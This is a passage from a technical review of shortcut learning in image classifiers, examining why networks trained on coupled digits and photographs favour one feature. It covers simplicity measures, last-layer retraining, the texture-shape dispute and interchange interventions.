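| Position | One fixed corner | Roughly central | Varies |
| Channels | One of its own | One of its own | Three |

The photograph's figure comes from a network trained on photographs alone, while the other two come from networks that also received a coarse feature. Reliability and lack of variation both follow the same order as Du's hierarchy. The separate channels may also help the digit, because a filter in the first layer can respond to the digit's channel and give the photograph no weight, so the network never has to separate the two.

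The swapped design is evidence against reliability being the whole explanation. In that design, the network only has to tell whether the photograph shows an automobile or a cat, and Du's photograph-only network distinguished vehicles from animals with 98.30% accuracy. Yet the digit won at least 98.5% of the conflicts, since overall accuracy was 99.24% and half the test pairs contained no conflict.

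A rough calculation shows how lopsided this is. Suppose a network adds the log-odds from the two features, and that the evidence from each one varies between images along a bell curve. If $\mu$ is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share equal to the feature's accuracy, the digit should win this share of conflicts:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{digit}}^2 - \mu_{\text{photo}}^2}{\sqrt{\mu_{\text{digit}}^2 + \mu_{\text{photo}}^2}}\right)$$

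Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the standard bell curve below $z$. With accuracies of 99.9% for the digit and 98.3% for the photograph, the digit should win about 91% of conflicts. If the digit's accuracy were 99.5%, it should win only 74%. Real evidence may not follow bell curves, but the digit seems to have counted for more than its reliability alone would justify.

The swapped design has its own complication because the network has to learn the digits to separate a 1 from a 2, which the photograph cannot do. Once it has learned them, it gains little from the photograph. However, the photograph was just as necessary in the main example as the digits are here, and the digit still overrode it.

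### Varying one property at a time

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that Du's datasets mix. *Predictivity* is how often a feature indicates the right label. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

Their artificial examples start from two hidden numbers, one for each feature. The researchers turn each number into a pattern across a 100-number input, multiply the pattern by an amplification factor, and add the two patterns. The features therefore share input channels, unlike Du's digit and photograph. One feature indicates the label correctly 90% of the time. The other, the potential shortcut, is equally or less predictive and at least as strongly amplified.

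The researchers trained networks on 3,200 examples, tested them on 900 combinations of the two features, and averaged over ten runs. The features were correlated, so some use of the shortcut was justified, and the researchers therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was the less predictive feature. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while networks with only linear units had relatively little bias.

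Hermann and colleagues also analysed a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's amplification and $\mu$ is the distance of each label's average from the midpoint between the two averages. By the paper's formula, $\mu$ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. About 24% more amplification is therefore enough to make the network more sensitive to the less predictive feature. The proof relies on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias.

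The effect also appeared in images. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network favoured the larger object, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. The networks recognised birds better when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or removed the background's colour.

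Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested more properties with simpler images. They used three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles, which form 45 pairs. They divided the pairs into nine datasets of five classes, with one pair per class. Each feature appeared only once in a dataset, so either member of a pair was enough to identify the class. After training ResNet-18 on a dataset, they showed it pairs that combined features from different classes and counted how often its classification matched each feature.

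Features that covered more pixels overrode others more often. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the preferences reversed, and shape, texture and colour had no inherent advantage. A coloured circle lost influence when its hue varied more between images, when it was missing from some training images of its class, or when its blue moved closer to the green of another circle. Wolff and Wolff summarise this as signal minus noise, but their formula has no units or weights, so it cannot predict which feature will prevail when a large one also varies a lot.

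Pixel count and variation favour different features in Du's data. A photograph fills 1,024 positions in three channels, while a digit is a few strokes on black, so pixel count alone would favour the photograph. But the digit varies less than the photograph, and the patch varies less still. Because the digit overrides the photograph, signal strength can't depend on pixel count alone, though it could still explain the result if low variation outweighs a small pixel count.

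### Features that a network learns fastest

Availability may come down to speed of learning. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study this with the *neural tangent kernel*. For every pair of examples, the kernel records how much a small training step on one would change the network's output for the other, which is close to the idea of local elasticity. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the network learns independently of one another, and each has an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that sets its speed. In a very wide network trained with squared error, the share of a pattern still unlearned after time $t$ is

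$$e^{-\eta \lambda t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network still has 63% of the slow pattern to learn when only 1% of the fast one remains.

For linear networks, Lim and colleagues prove that patterns shared by large groups of training examples have larger eigenvalues. If 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water, the background therefore has an advantage early in training. This advantage can remain after training, because larger groups also have more influence on the final output when examples vary within each group.

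The researchers then tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Labels based on the shortcut matched the fastest patterns better than the correct labels did. In another test, enlarging a patch in the corner of a digit image from one pixel to seven by seven increased the match. The evidence from the photographs is weakened because the researchers identified the shortcut labels from the network's predictions.

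Unequal group sizes cannot explain Du's main example in the same way. All four classes are the same size, and no training image breaks the coupling, so there is no minority group. But eigenvalues also grow with the strength of a group's average signal, so the network could still learn a digit faster.

A separate question is why a network uses a shortcut at all when another feature already determines the label. According to Lim and colleagues, Aahlad Puli and others attributed this in 2023 to *max-margin bias*, a tendency of training to keep increasing the distance between examples and the decision boundary even after the network classifies every example correctly. Their explanation was for linear networks trained with cross-entropy, the measure of error Du used.

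An invented example shows the incentive. Suppose two features always agree with the label, but the correct one has values of 1 and −1 while the shortcut has values of 3 and −3. A linear network adds the two values, each multiplied by a weight, and has to reach a score of at least 1 in the right direction:

| Features used | Weight on correct feature | Weight on shortcut | Sum of squared weights |
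|---|---|---|---|
| Correct feature only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The smallest weights that fit the labels use both features, and gradient descent starting from zero weights converges to this solution. The shortcut then supplies 0.9 of the score and the correct feature 0.1, so the output follows the shortcut when they disagree. A feature can determine the label perfectly and still be overridden, because using the stronger signal as well does not increase the training loss.

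Puli and others proposed penalising large outputs to limit the margin. Lim and colleagues prove that, for a linear network, a very strong penalty only moves the decision boundary to where squared error would put it. Shortcuts influence that boundary too. In the example above, squared error gives the same three-to-one ratio. Max-margin bias can therefore be a cause of shortcut use without being the only one.

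### What "simple" can mean

Researchers have defined simplicity in several ways that don't depend on which feature overrides the other. Shah and colleagues counted linear pieces, and three other definitions relate to the order in which networks learn.

| Source | A feature is simple if | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Marty and colleagues | A rule based on it has a short description | Extra error on new examples before training converges |
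| Scimeca and colleagues | A small network can learn it | Number of weights needed |
| Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) | Few hidden units can express it | Number of effective units at each stage of training |

Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression. The cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, $L$, plus the number of bits needed to correct its predictions, $\ell$ for each of $N$ training examples. A complex rule costs more to describe but may need fewer corrections, so it becomes the cheaper one once the dataset is larger than

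$$N^{*} = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}} - \ell_{\text{complex}}}$$

If the complex rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per example, the switch to it happens at 10,000 examples. The switch never happens if the simple rule is just as accurate, because the complex rule then saves no bits per example.

To estimate $L$ for one feature, the researchers shuffled all the others, trained networks on increasing amounts of data, and added up the excess error on examples the networks had not yet seen, so a feature that a network learns from few examples has a low $L$. They tested the theory on coloured digits with a small watermark, where the task was to tell digits below 5 from those above it. Across configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another had a correlation of 0.976. However,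 the theory predicts abrupt changes, while the networks shifted gradually and used a mixture of features near the switch.

More data did not always help. As the amount of data grew, networks switched from using colour to using the shape of the digit, and then to using the watermarks, which predicted the label better in training but were not reliable elsewhere. The switch to watermarks took more data when there were more watermark patterns to learn.

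For Du's main example, this account favours the rule from the previous section that combines the digit with the distinction between vehicles and animals. That rule does not require distinguishing cats from dogs, so it is probably shorter than a rule for recognising all four kinds of photograph. It also makes fewer errors on matched pairs. If it is both shorter and more accurate, more data of the same kind would not make a rule based on the photograph alone better.

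Scimeca and colleagues measured complexity by training versions of ResNet20 of different sizes on one cue at a time and recording how many weights a version needed to get more than 99% of the training labels right. Colour took about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 weights were not enough. ResNet20 had preferred the cues in the same order when all four predicted the label. Four cues can be ordered in 24 ways, so the match is unlikely to be chance.

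Their explanation is that simple solutions are more abundant. Earlier theoretical work gives an upper limit on how often random weights produce a particular input-output rule $f$, and the limit falls exponentially as the complexity $K(f)$ increases:

$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f) + b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ do not depend on the rule. If simple rules occupy far more of the space of possible weights, training is more likely to end at a simple rule. The researchers found some support for this by following paths between a network that used colour and one that used orientation. Every network along these paths still solved the training task, and colour remained dominant for most of each path.

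The evidence is less consistent for the cues in the middle. When the researchers altered a network's weights and retrained it, reliance on shape survived larger alterations than reliance on scale, although scale was simpler and more preferred. Another limitation is that the formula describes weights chosen at random, which is not how gradient descent chooses them.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, analyse how networks change during training. A network that starts with very small weights can behave for a time as if it had a single hidden unit, which may be a neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. It approaches the best solution one unit can express, where the error stops falling because the slope is almost flat. This point is a *saddle*, from which some directions still lead downhill.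 The network eventually moves along one of them and starts to use a second effective unit, and the error drops again.

In the linear case, the gaps between stages depend on how strongly different directions in the input correlate with the output. If the two strongest correlations are $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the initial weights have size $\epsilon$, then by the time the network has learned the first direction, its weights along the second have a size of about

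$$\epsilon^{\,1 - s_2/s_1}$$

With initial weights of 0.001 and a second correlation half as strong as the first, this is about 0.03, so the stages are distinct. If the second correlation is 90% as strong, it is about 0.5, and the stages overlap. The paper's conference version, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), distinguishes these stages from those caused by differences in units' starting weights. The detailed analysis covers two-layer networks, and larger starting weights can produce smooth learning with no plateaus.

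A network need not use features in the order it learned them, as in Fazla and Hashemi's system. Stage-by-stage learning could explain a decision tree, but it could equally explain why the digit has a large gain in an additive rule.

### When networks abandon a shortcut

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, ask when networks give up a shortcut they have learned. They put coloured borders around CIFAR-10 photographs, with one colour per class, and varied how often the border matched the class. They tested the network on photographs without borders.

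| Share of training images with the matching border | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

The network did no better than guessing among ten classes when the borders matched the labels perfectly, but it learned a good deal about the photographs when 5% of the examples were exceptions. This agrees with the compression account, in which adding a complex rule never improves compression if the simple one makes no errors. However, each border corresponded to a single label, while each of Du's digits is compatible with two.

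The paper's explanation is less convincing than its table. Truong and Truong propose that shortcut solutions have larger weights, and that weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, slowly pushes the network towards a better solution. They predict that shortcuts persist when weight decay is weak. Yet accuracy without borders was highest with weak decay, at 58% to 69%, compared with 55% to 58% with intermediate decay and 26% to 44% with strong decay. The predicted relation between weight decay and the length of the delay also did not hold on these images. In one passage, the paper contradicts its own explanation by assuming that shortcut solutions have smaller weights.

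### A warning from the texture-shape dispute

Tests that set two features against each other have a longer history in research on texture and shape. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and others made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly classified the images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks have a texture bias.

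Wolff and Wolff noticed that the texture in these images covered the background as well as the object. They kept the same ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, and changed only the test images. *Shape bias* is the number of answers that matched the shape divided by the number that matched either the shape or the texture. The last two columns show the published figures converted to shares of all images.

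| Test images | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| Texture removed from the background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| Background removed, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| Background removed, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

The same network could therefore seem biased towards texture or towards shape, depending on how much of each cue the images contained. The last row also shows a weakness of the shape bias score. The score was highest there, although the network gave fewer shape answers than at 50% size. It rose because texture answers fell even faster, and more than half of the answers matched neither cue.

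Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make the same point about backgrounds and add two others. The texture images also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer might have come from either. People had answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting images into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a six-by-six grid. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without overall shape, but only 28% without local shape. People kept 76% without local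 shape. The same network trained with a more modern procedure kept 62%, so the weakness was not built into the architecture.

These percentages are comparable only if each operation does similar damage. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling 36 pieces may destroy more information than smoothing does. They devised an index of damage based on handcrafted measurements of local patterns in an image. The index is the fall, after an operation, in the ratio of the distance between categories to the variation within them. When they compared blurring with a grid distortion at equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring. They concluded that the networks rely more on texture after all.

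The two experiments differed in more than calibration. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the edge-preserving filter with Gaussian blur, and the shuffled pieces with a smooth distortion. Burgert and colleagues found that Gaussian blur preserved less shape than the edge-preserving filter, scoring 0.66 against 0.80 on a scale where 1 means no loss. Some of the damage attributed to missing texture may therefore come from missing edges. The index also depends on the chosen measurements, and a network may use information that those measurements don't capture.

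The dispute has helped separate two questions. Jiang and colleagues distinguish *cue preference*, which cue a network follows when two disagree, from *feature reliance*, how much its ordinary recognition depends on each cue. A network can follow texture in every conflict and still need shape to recognise most photographs.

Du's main example shows how much measures of preference and reliance can differ. The digit won nearly every conflict, which is a strong preference. But a network that follows the coarse-first rule would rely on both features equally if reliance were measured by shuffling one feature across matched pairs. With shuffled digits, it would be right when the new digit happened to fit, and with shuffled photographs, when the new photograph happened to show the right kind of object. Each happens half the time, so shuffling either feature would cut accuracy from about 100% to 50%.

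### Controls for an uneven coupling

An experiment that attributes priority to complexity needs to hold the rival properties constant, or at least vary them separately. For the digit and the photograph, three changes would be especially useful:

| Rival explanation | Change to Du's design | Result that would support the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Blur the digits until a network trained on them alone is no more accurate than one trained on photographs alone | The digit stops winning |
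| Signal strength | Put both features in the same channels and vary the digit's brightness | The winner changes with brightness |
| Variation | Use one unchanging photograph for each class and keep the handwriting varied | The photograph wins |

For the reliability control, the experimenter should blur digits rather than replace some of them with wrong ones. Wrong digits would break the coupling, and training would then push the network to learn more from the photographs. Blurring also weakens the signal, so the brightness test is also needed. The most informative result of that test would be the brightness at which the network switches from relying on the digit to relying on the photograph, because it measures the size of the digit's advantage.

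The third change would also test what "complex" means. A single photograph of a dog contains far more detail than a handwritten 1, but a network could learn to recognise that photograph from very few examples. If the unchanging photograph overrode the digit, the detail in a picture would matter less than the variety of pictures that share a label. That result would fit complexity as Marty and colleagues measure it, but not the idea that photographs are complex in themselves.

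Baselines should test the distinction that the network needs to make. In the main example, this means testing the digit on telling vehicles from animals as well as on recognising all four classes. For each distinction, the experimenter can train on one feature with the other shuffled and record accuracy at several dataset sizes, because two features that reach the same final accuracy may take very different numbers of examples to learn.

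These measurements should come before the coupling experiment, so that the ranking by difficulty predicts the outcome. The experiment also needs more features. Patches, digits and photographs can be ranked in only six ways, so an arbitrary ranking would match the observed one a sixth of the time. With five features, the chance would be 1 in 120. The experimenter could also include features that are reliable but slow to learn, or faint but unvarying, so that the rival explanations predict different rankings.

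## Evidence from inside the network

A confusion matrix shows that Du's network answers "cat" for a dog with a 1, but not why. The network might have identified the dog but based its answer on the digit, or it might never have learned to separate dogs from cats. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the network's internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. This activity could also help to show whether the network uses the digit to narrow the labels before using the photograph to choose one.

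### Retraining the last layer

In a network like ResNet-18, all the layers except the last turn an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer computes each label's logit as a weighted sum of these features. A network that confuses dogs with cats may therefore lack features that distinguish them, or it may have such features but give them too little weight.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separate these cases with a method they call Deep Feature Reweighting:

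1. Train the network as usual on data that contain the spurious correlation.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Collect a smaller set of new images in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.
4. Pass these images through the frozen layers and record their features.
5. Fit a new last layer to the recorded features by logistic regression, and test it on further images.

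The researchers repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They also penalised large weights in a way that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The new layer can change only how much each feature counts, so if it recognises the photographs well, the frozen layers were already extracting the necessary features.

Waterbirds contains images of birds on land or water backgrounds, and the background matched the bird in 95% of training images. Retraining raised *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately, from 74.9% to 92.9%. For predicting hair colour in CelebA's images of faces, where gender is the spurious feature, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The researchers concluded that the main problem was the last layer's weights, not the features.

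The effect was smaller for texture and shape. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with scrambled textures raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas a network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigated reports that retraining helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the old. It found no improvement over ordinary training when the combinations of label and spurious feature were equally unbalanced in both sets, and large improvements when the new set was better balanced. In Du's main example, a new set with the original coupling would contain no mismatched pairs, so nothing in it would train the new layer to ignore the digit.

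### Du's network after retraining

Du took the network from the main example and retrained its last layer on images that paired digits and photographs freely. The baseline in the table is the network trained on photographs alone.

| Network | Accuracy | Semantic accuracy | Accuracy when the kind of object is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled, before retraining | 49.24% | 96.83% | 50.9% |
| Coupled, after retraining | 68.12% | 97.55% | 69.8% |
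| Baseline | 87.75% | 98.30% | 89.3% |

The last column is accuracy divided by semantic accuracy. Among answers that correctly name a vehicle or an animal, it gives the share that also have the right label, so guessing would score 50%. The network scored 50.9% before retraining, but it wasn't guessing: it was nearly always right on matched pairs and nearly always wrong on mismatched ones.

After retraining, the network chose correctly between cat and dog, or between automobile and truck, 69.8% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the baseline. Its margin over guessing was about half the baseline's. The shortfall is larger in bits. If errors are equally common in both directions, the retrained network's answer provides about 0.12 bits of information about a two-way choice, compared with about 0.51 for the baseline's.

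The result does show that the features contained more than the network's answer. If they had recorded only the answer, a dog with a 1 and a cat with a 1 would have had the same features, no new layer could have separated them, and accuracy would have stayed near 49%. Something close to this happens in *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training images in a class converge on the class average. Hill and colleagues looked for neural collapse on four standard datasets and found that it did not seem to occur within the usual length of training.

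Du suggests that the intermediate layers may lose some information about the photograph. The paper also concludes that the network captures semantic information that its last-layer features cannot fully convey. This cannot be literally true, because a single linear layer computes the network's answers from those features. Any information about the photograph in the answers must already be in the features, in a form that a linear layer can use.

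The conflict is only apparent, because the features separate vehicles from animals almost as well as the baseline's do but separate cats from dogs much less well. During training the network needed the photograph only to tell vehicles from animals, since the digit determined the rest. The result therefore fits better with the account in which the network learned just two distinctions than with one in which the digit overrode accurate information from the photograph. However, the 70% is too high for a network with no information about cats and dogs.

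It may also be an underestimate. Du does not specify whether the photographs used for retraining were new to the network. The coupled training set may have used every CIFAR-10 training photograph in the four classes, which would have left few unseen ones. Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly worse results when they reused training images. The features of an image the network was trained on can reflect memorised details, and a new layer that relies on these will do worse on other photographs.

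### Lost, never learned or hard to read

The pixels contain everything that a network could learn about a photograph. To say that a later layer "represents" the difference between cats and dogs means that the layer makes this difference easy to read. A poor result from retraining has several possible causes, and each predicts something different:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
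|---|---|---|
| Later layers discard the difference | Fit the new classifier to features from earlier layers | An earlier layer does better than the last |
| Long training erodes it | Retrain copies of the network saved during training | An earlier copy does better |
| The network never learned it | Retrain a network that learned only to tell vehicles from animals | Both networks score about the same |
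| A linear layer cannot read it | Fit a small nonlinear network to the same features | The nonlinear network does much better |

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a control like the one in the third row. They joined a 0 or a 1 to a photograph of a car or truck and trained ResNet-20 from random weights. When the digit always matched the photograph, worst-group accuracy was 0%, and Du notes that retraining the last layer raised it to only 62%, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained a network on the digits alone and retrained its last layer in the same way. It reached 61.4%, although its training had included no photographs before the last layer was retrained.

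Features learned for digits are therefore enough to explain the 62%, so it is not evidence that the first network had learned anything about cars and trucks. When a second handwritten digit, a 7 or a 9, replaced the photograph, however, retraining reached 99%, compared with 92.5% for the control. The network must therefore have learned something about the second digit, even though its training task did not require this. The photograph feature was also easy to recover when 1% of the training images broke the coupling.

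The same researchers got a much better result on Waterbirds under perfect coupling. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on such birds. But this network was pretrained on ImageNet. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that earlier work had reached about 88% on Waterbirds just by fitting a new classifier to an ImageNet network. The network may therefore have learned its bird features from ImageNet and kept them through the coupled training.

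Du's network started from random weights, so the result for cars and trucks is the closer comparison. Du did not run a control for the main example. The most informative control would be to train a network to tell vehicles from animals, then retrain its last layer on all four labels. If that network also chose correctly between cats and dogs about 70% of the time, there would be no reason to think that the coupled network had learned this difference and then lost it.

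Hameed and colleagues tried something close to the test in the first row. Their new classifier could use features from any layer of a ResNet-50. Compared with ordinary last-layer retraining, this raised worst-group accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, a set of skin images, but lowered it from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. Most of the selected features came from the later layers. The gains on CelebA and HAM10000 were small, far less than the gap that retraining left in Du's network.

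As for erosion, longer training in Tsoy and Konstantinov's 2024 experiment made the information about the photographs fainter but probably did not remove it.

The choice of classifier can also determine whether the same features seem badly contaminated or almost intact. Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026), in *SpurAudio*, mixed sounds such as coughing with unrelated background noise and compared the networks' features with those for the clean sounds. They treated each list of features as an arrow with a length and a direction. The noise shortened the arrows, from an average of 83 to 59 in one network, but hardly changed how well their direction matched that of the clean sounds. Classifiers that compare only directions were more robust to changes of background than those that also depend on length.

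### Where training on the coupling does its damage

Retraining the last layer divides a network at a single point, while Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, move the dividing point through the whole network. They blended small handwritten digits into the corners of CIFAR-10 photographs, which have ten classes. In the clean set the digits were random, and in the coupled set the digit matched the photograph's class in at least 127 of every 128 images.

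The researchers divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained different blocks on different data. When the early blocks learn from coupled images and the later ones from clean images, any remaining loss of accuracy comes from the early blocks, which have made the photograph harder to use. The researchers call this *forgetting*. They also did the reverse, training the early blocks on clean images and the later ones on coupled images. The accuracy this recovers measures *encoding*, which is how far the early blocks had caused the later ones to rely on the digit.

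For a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, the coupling raised the error rate on clean test images from 7.0% to 48.4%. The blocks contributed to this increase as follows:

| Block | Share of encoding | Share of forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (first convolution) | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 48.9% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 32.9% | 17.5% |
| 6 (last layer) | 0.1% | 73.9% |

Nearly three-quarters of the forgetting occurred in the last layer. With SGD, which Du used, the share was 70.0%, so training only the last layer on clean images would have recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy. Retraining recovered about 49% of the gap between Du's network and the baseline. The two experiments are not equivalent, because Tsoy and Konstantinov's last layer learned from clean images throughout training and their coupling was not perfect, so features for the photograph were still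 somewhat useful during training.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that a network first encodes the spurious feature and then gradually forgets the other. This resembles Du's hierarchy, but the shares show where the choice of training data affects later errors, not where the network detects the digit. If clean training would also have produced first-block filters that respond to the digit, that block would get almost no share of the encoding, even though the digit was already detectable there.

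The location also varies with the network and the feature. In a small vision transformer trained on the same images, the first block accounted for 23.7% of the encoding, and for 75.3% when the digits were fainter. In CelebA, where the spurious feature was gender, ResNet-18 did most of the encoding in its fifth block.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested this more directly. The researchers added an artificial marker to every training image that showed disease and attached a small classifier to each of several layers. They then compared these classifiers' confidence with that of classifiers on a network trained without markers. Noise spread over the whole image raised confidence in the earliest layers, while markers confined to one place raised it mainly in later layers. Both kinds of marker predicted the disease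 perfectly, so the difference must come from their form. In the SpurAudio networks, the effect of background noise appeared in the first layer and continued through the rest.

### What order can mean in a feedforward network

Du's networks process each image in one pass. If $h_\ell$ is the activity that enters layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ is the layer's computation, then

$$h_1 = f_0(\text{digit}, \text{photograph}), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

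The network receives the digit and the photograph together, so "digit first" can only mean that the digit has its effect in an earlier layer than the photograph does. This order is less distinct in ResNet-18 because skip connections let information bypass a block unchanged.

A network that learned the digit before the photograph does not necessarily use them in that order across its layers. It might still combine them only in the last layer.

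Fitting a linear classifier to the activity of each layer can show where the digit, the kind of object and the final answer become readable. Finding that the digit becomes readable before the object would not be evidence that the network decides in stages, because that order reflects the images. A linear classifier can distinguish simple digits by their pixels, as Shah and colleagues' linear model did, so the digit would be readable before the first layer had done anything, whether the network was trained or had random weights.

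A readout can also detect information that plays little part in the network's answer, so showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained networks to recognise shapes whose position was weakly correlated with the label. The last hidden layer of one network partly grouped images by position, although the correlation had not reduced accuracy on test images where position was random.

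### Swapping activity between two images

In an *interchange intervention*, a researcher runs the network on one image, the source, and records the activity of some internal units. The researcher then runs the network on another image, the base, but replaces those units' activity with the recorded values. If the units carry information about a particular property, the network should now respond as if the base shared that property with the source.

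Suppose the base is a dog with a 2 and the source is an automobile with a 1. In Du's main example, each possibility leads to a different answer:

| What the swapped activity carries | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Dog |
| The digit, or the pair of labels that go with it | Cat |
| The kind of object | Truck |
| Both | Automobile |

"Cat" is the informative answer because it belongs to neither image. It would show that, at that point, the network keeps the digit's effect separate from the photograph's.

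The theory behind these swaps is *causal abstraction*, which specifies when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated system. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines an intervention as fixing some variables at chosen values while the rules for all the others stay the same. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) explains that having a certain causal structure means that certain statements about the effects of interventions are true. To apply the theory, the researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a set of variables, matches each variable to part of the network, and makes the same replacement in the algorithm and the network.

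The usual score is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. Let $b$ be the base, $s$ the source, $h$ the activity in the chosen part of the network $N$, and $V$ the matching variable in the algorithm $A$. Over a set $P$ of pairs of images,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N(b;\ h \leftarrow h(s)) = A(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s))\,\big]$$

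where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. In the coarse-first rule, $V$ would be the pair of labels that the digit allows.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general theory and illustrates it with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. If the left pair matches in the base but the right pair does not, the answer is "no". Replacing the left pair's variable with its value from a source whose left pair does not match should change the answer to "yes".

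"Hierarchical" means something different here than it does for Du. The algorithm computes two intermediate results in parallel and then combines them, and neither result narrows the options for the other. A network could use the digit and the photograph in the same way, with one part detecting a 1, another detecting an animal, and a later layer combining them into "cat", and it would pass every swap in the table above.

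### Telling stages from a sum

An additive network would also pass the test, because replacing its digit scores with those for a 1 would turn "dog" into "cat" there too. The test is trivial at the input, because swapping the digit's channel just pairs the dog with a 1, and Du's confusion matrix already shows the result.

Each digit also goes with its own pair of labels, so recognising a 1 can't be distinguished from narrowing the choice to "automobile" or "cat". A better design would use two digits for each pair, such as 1 and 7 for automobiles and cats, and 2 and 9 for dogs and trucks, so that recognition has four possible results but narrowing has only two. If the network has a narrowing step, some of its activity should differ between 1 and 2 but not between 1 and 7, and swapping that activity should change which labels the network can choose.

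Even then, an additive network might give the same scores for a 1 and a 7. The test also has to show whether the digit changes what later layers do with the photograph. For any label, let $\ell(\text{dog}, 1)$ be its logit for a particular dog with a 1, and define the other terms in the same way. The interaction between the two features is

$$\big[\ell(\text{dog}, 1) - \ell(\text{dog}, 2)\big] - \big[\ell(\text{cat}, 1) - \ell(\text{cat}, 2)\big]$$

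If the network adds separate scores, changing the digit has the same effect for every photograph, so the interaction is zero. If the digit determines which comparison the network makes, the interaction should be large for at least some labels.

The same calculation works for the activity of any unit. In Du's network, the interaction must be zero in the first convolution, because that layer adds the contributions of the digit's channel and the photograph's channels before any nonlinear step. The layer where the interaction becomes large is where the network starts to combine the features substantially. A large interaction would not prove that the digit comes first, since a network that looked up pairs in a list would also have one. But a negligible interaction all the way to the logits would be strong evidence that the digit does not select the comparison.

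Kirichenko and colleagues report a result of this kind for Waterbirds. The logit for a complete image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, which suggests that the network processed the two almost independently. Their network had only two labels and was pretrained on ImageNet, so Du's networks might behave differently. Still, the finding shows that a network can rely heavily on a spurious feature without using the features in stages.

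### When the search is too flexible

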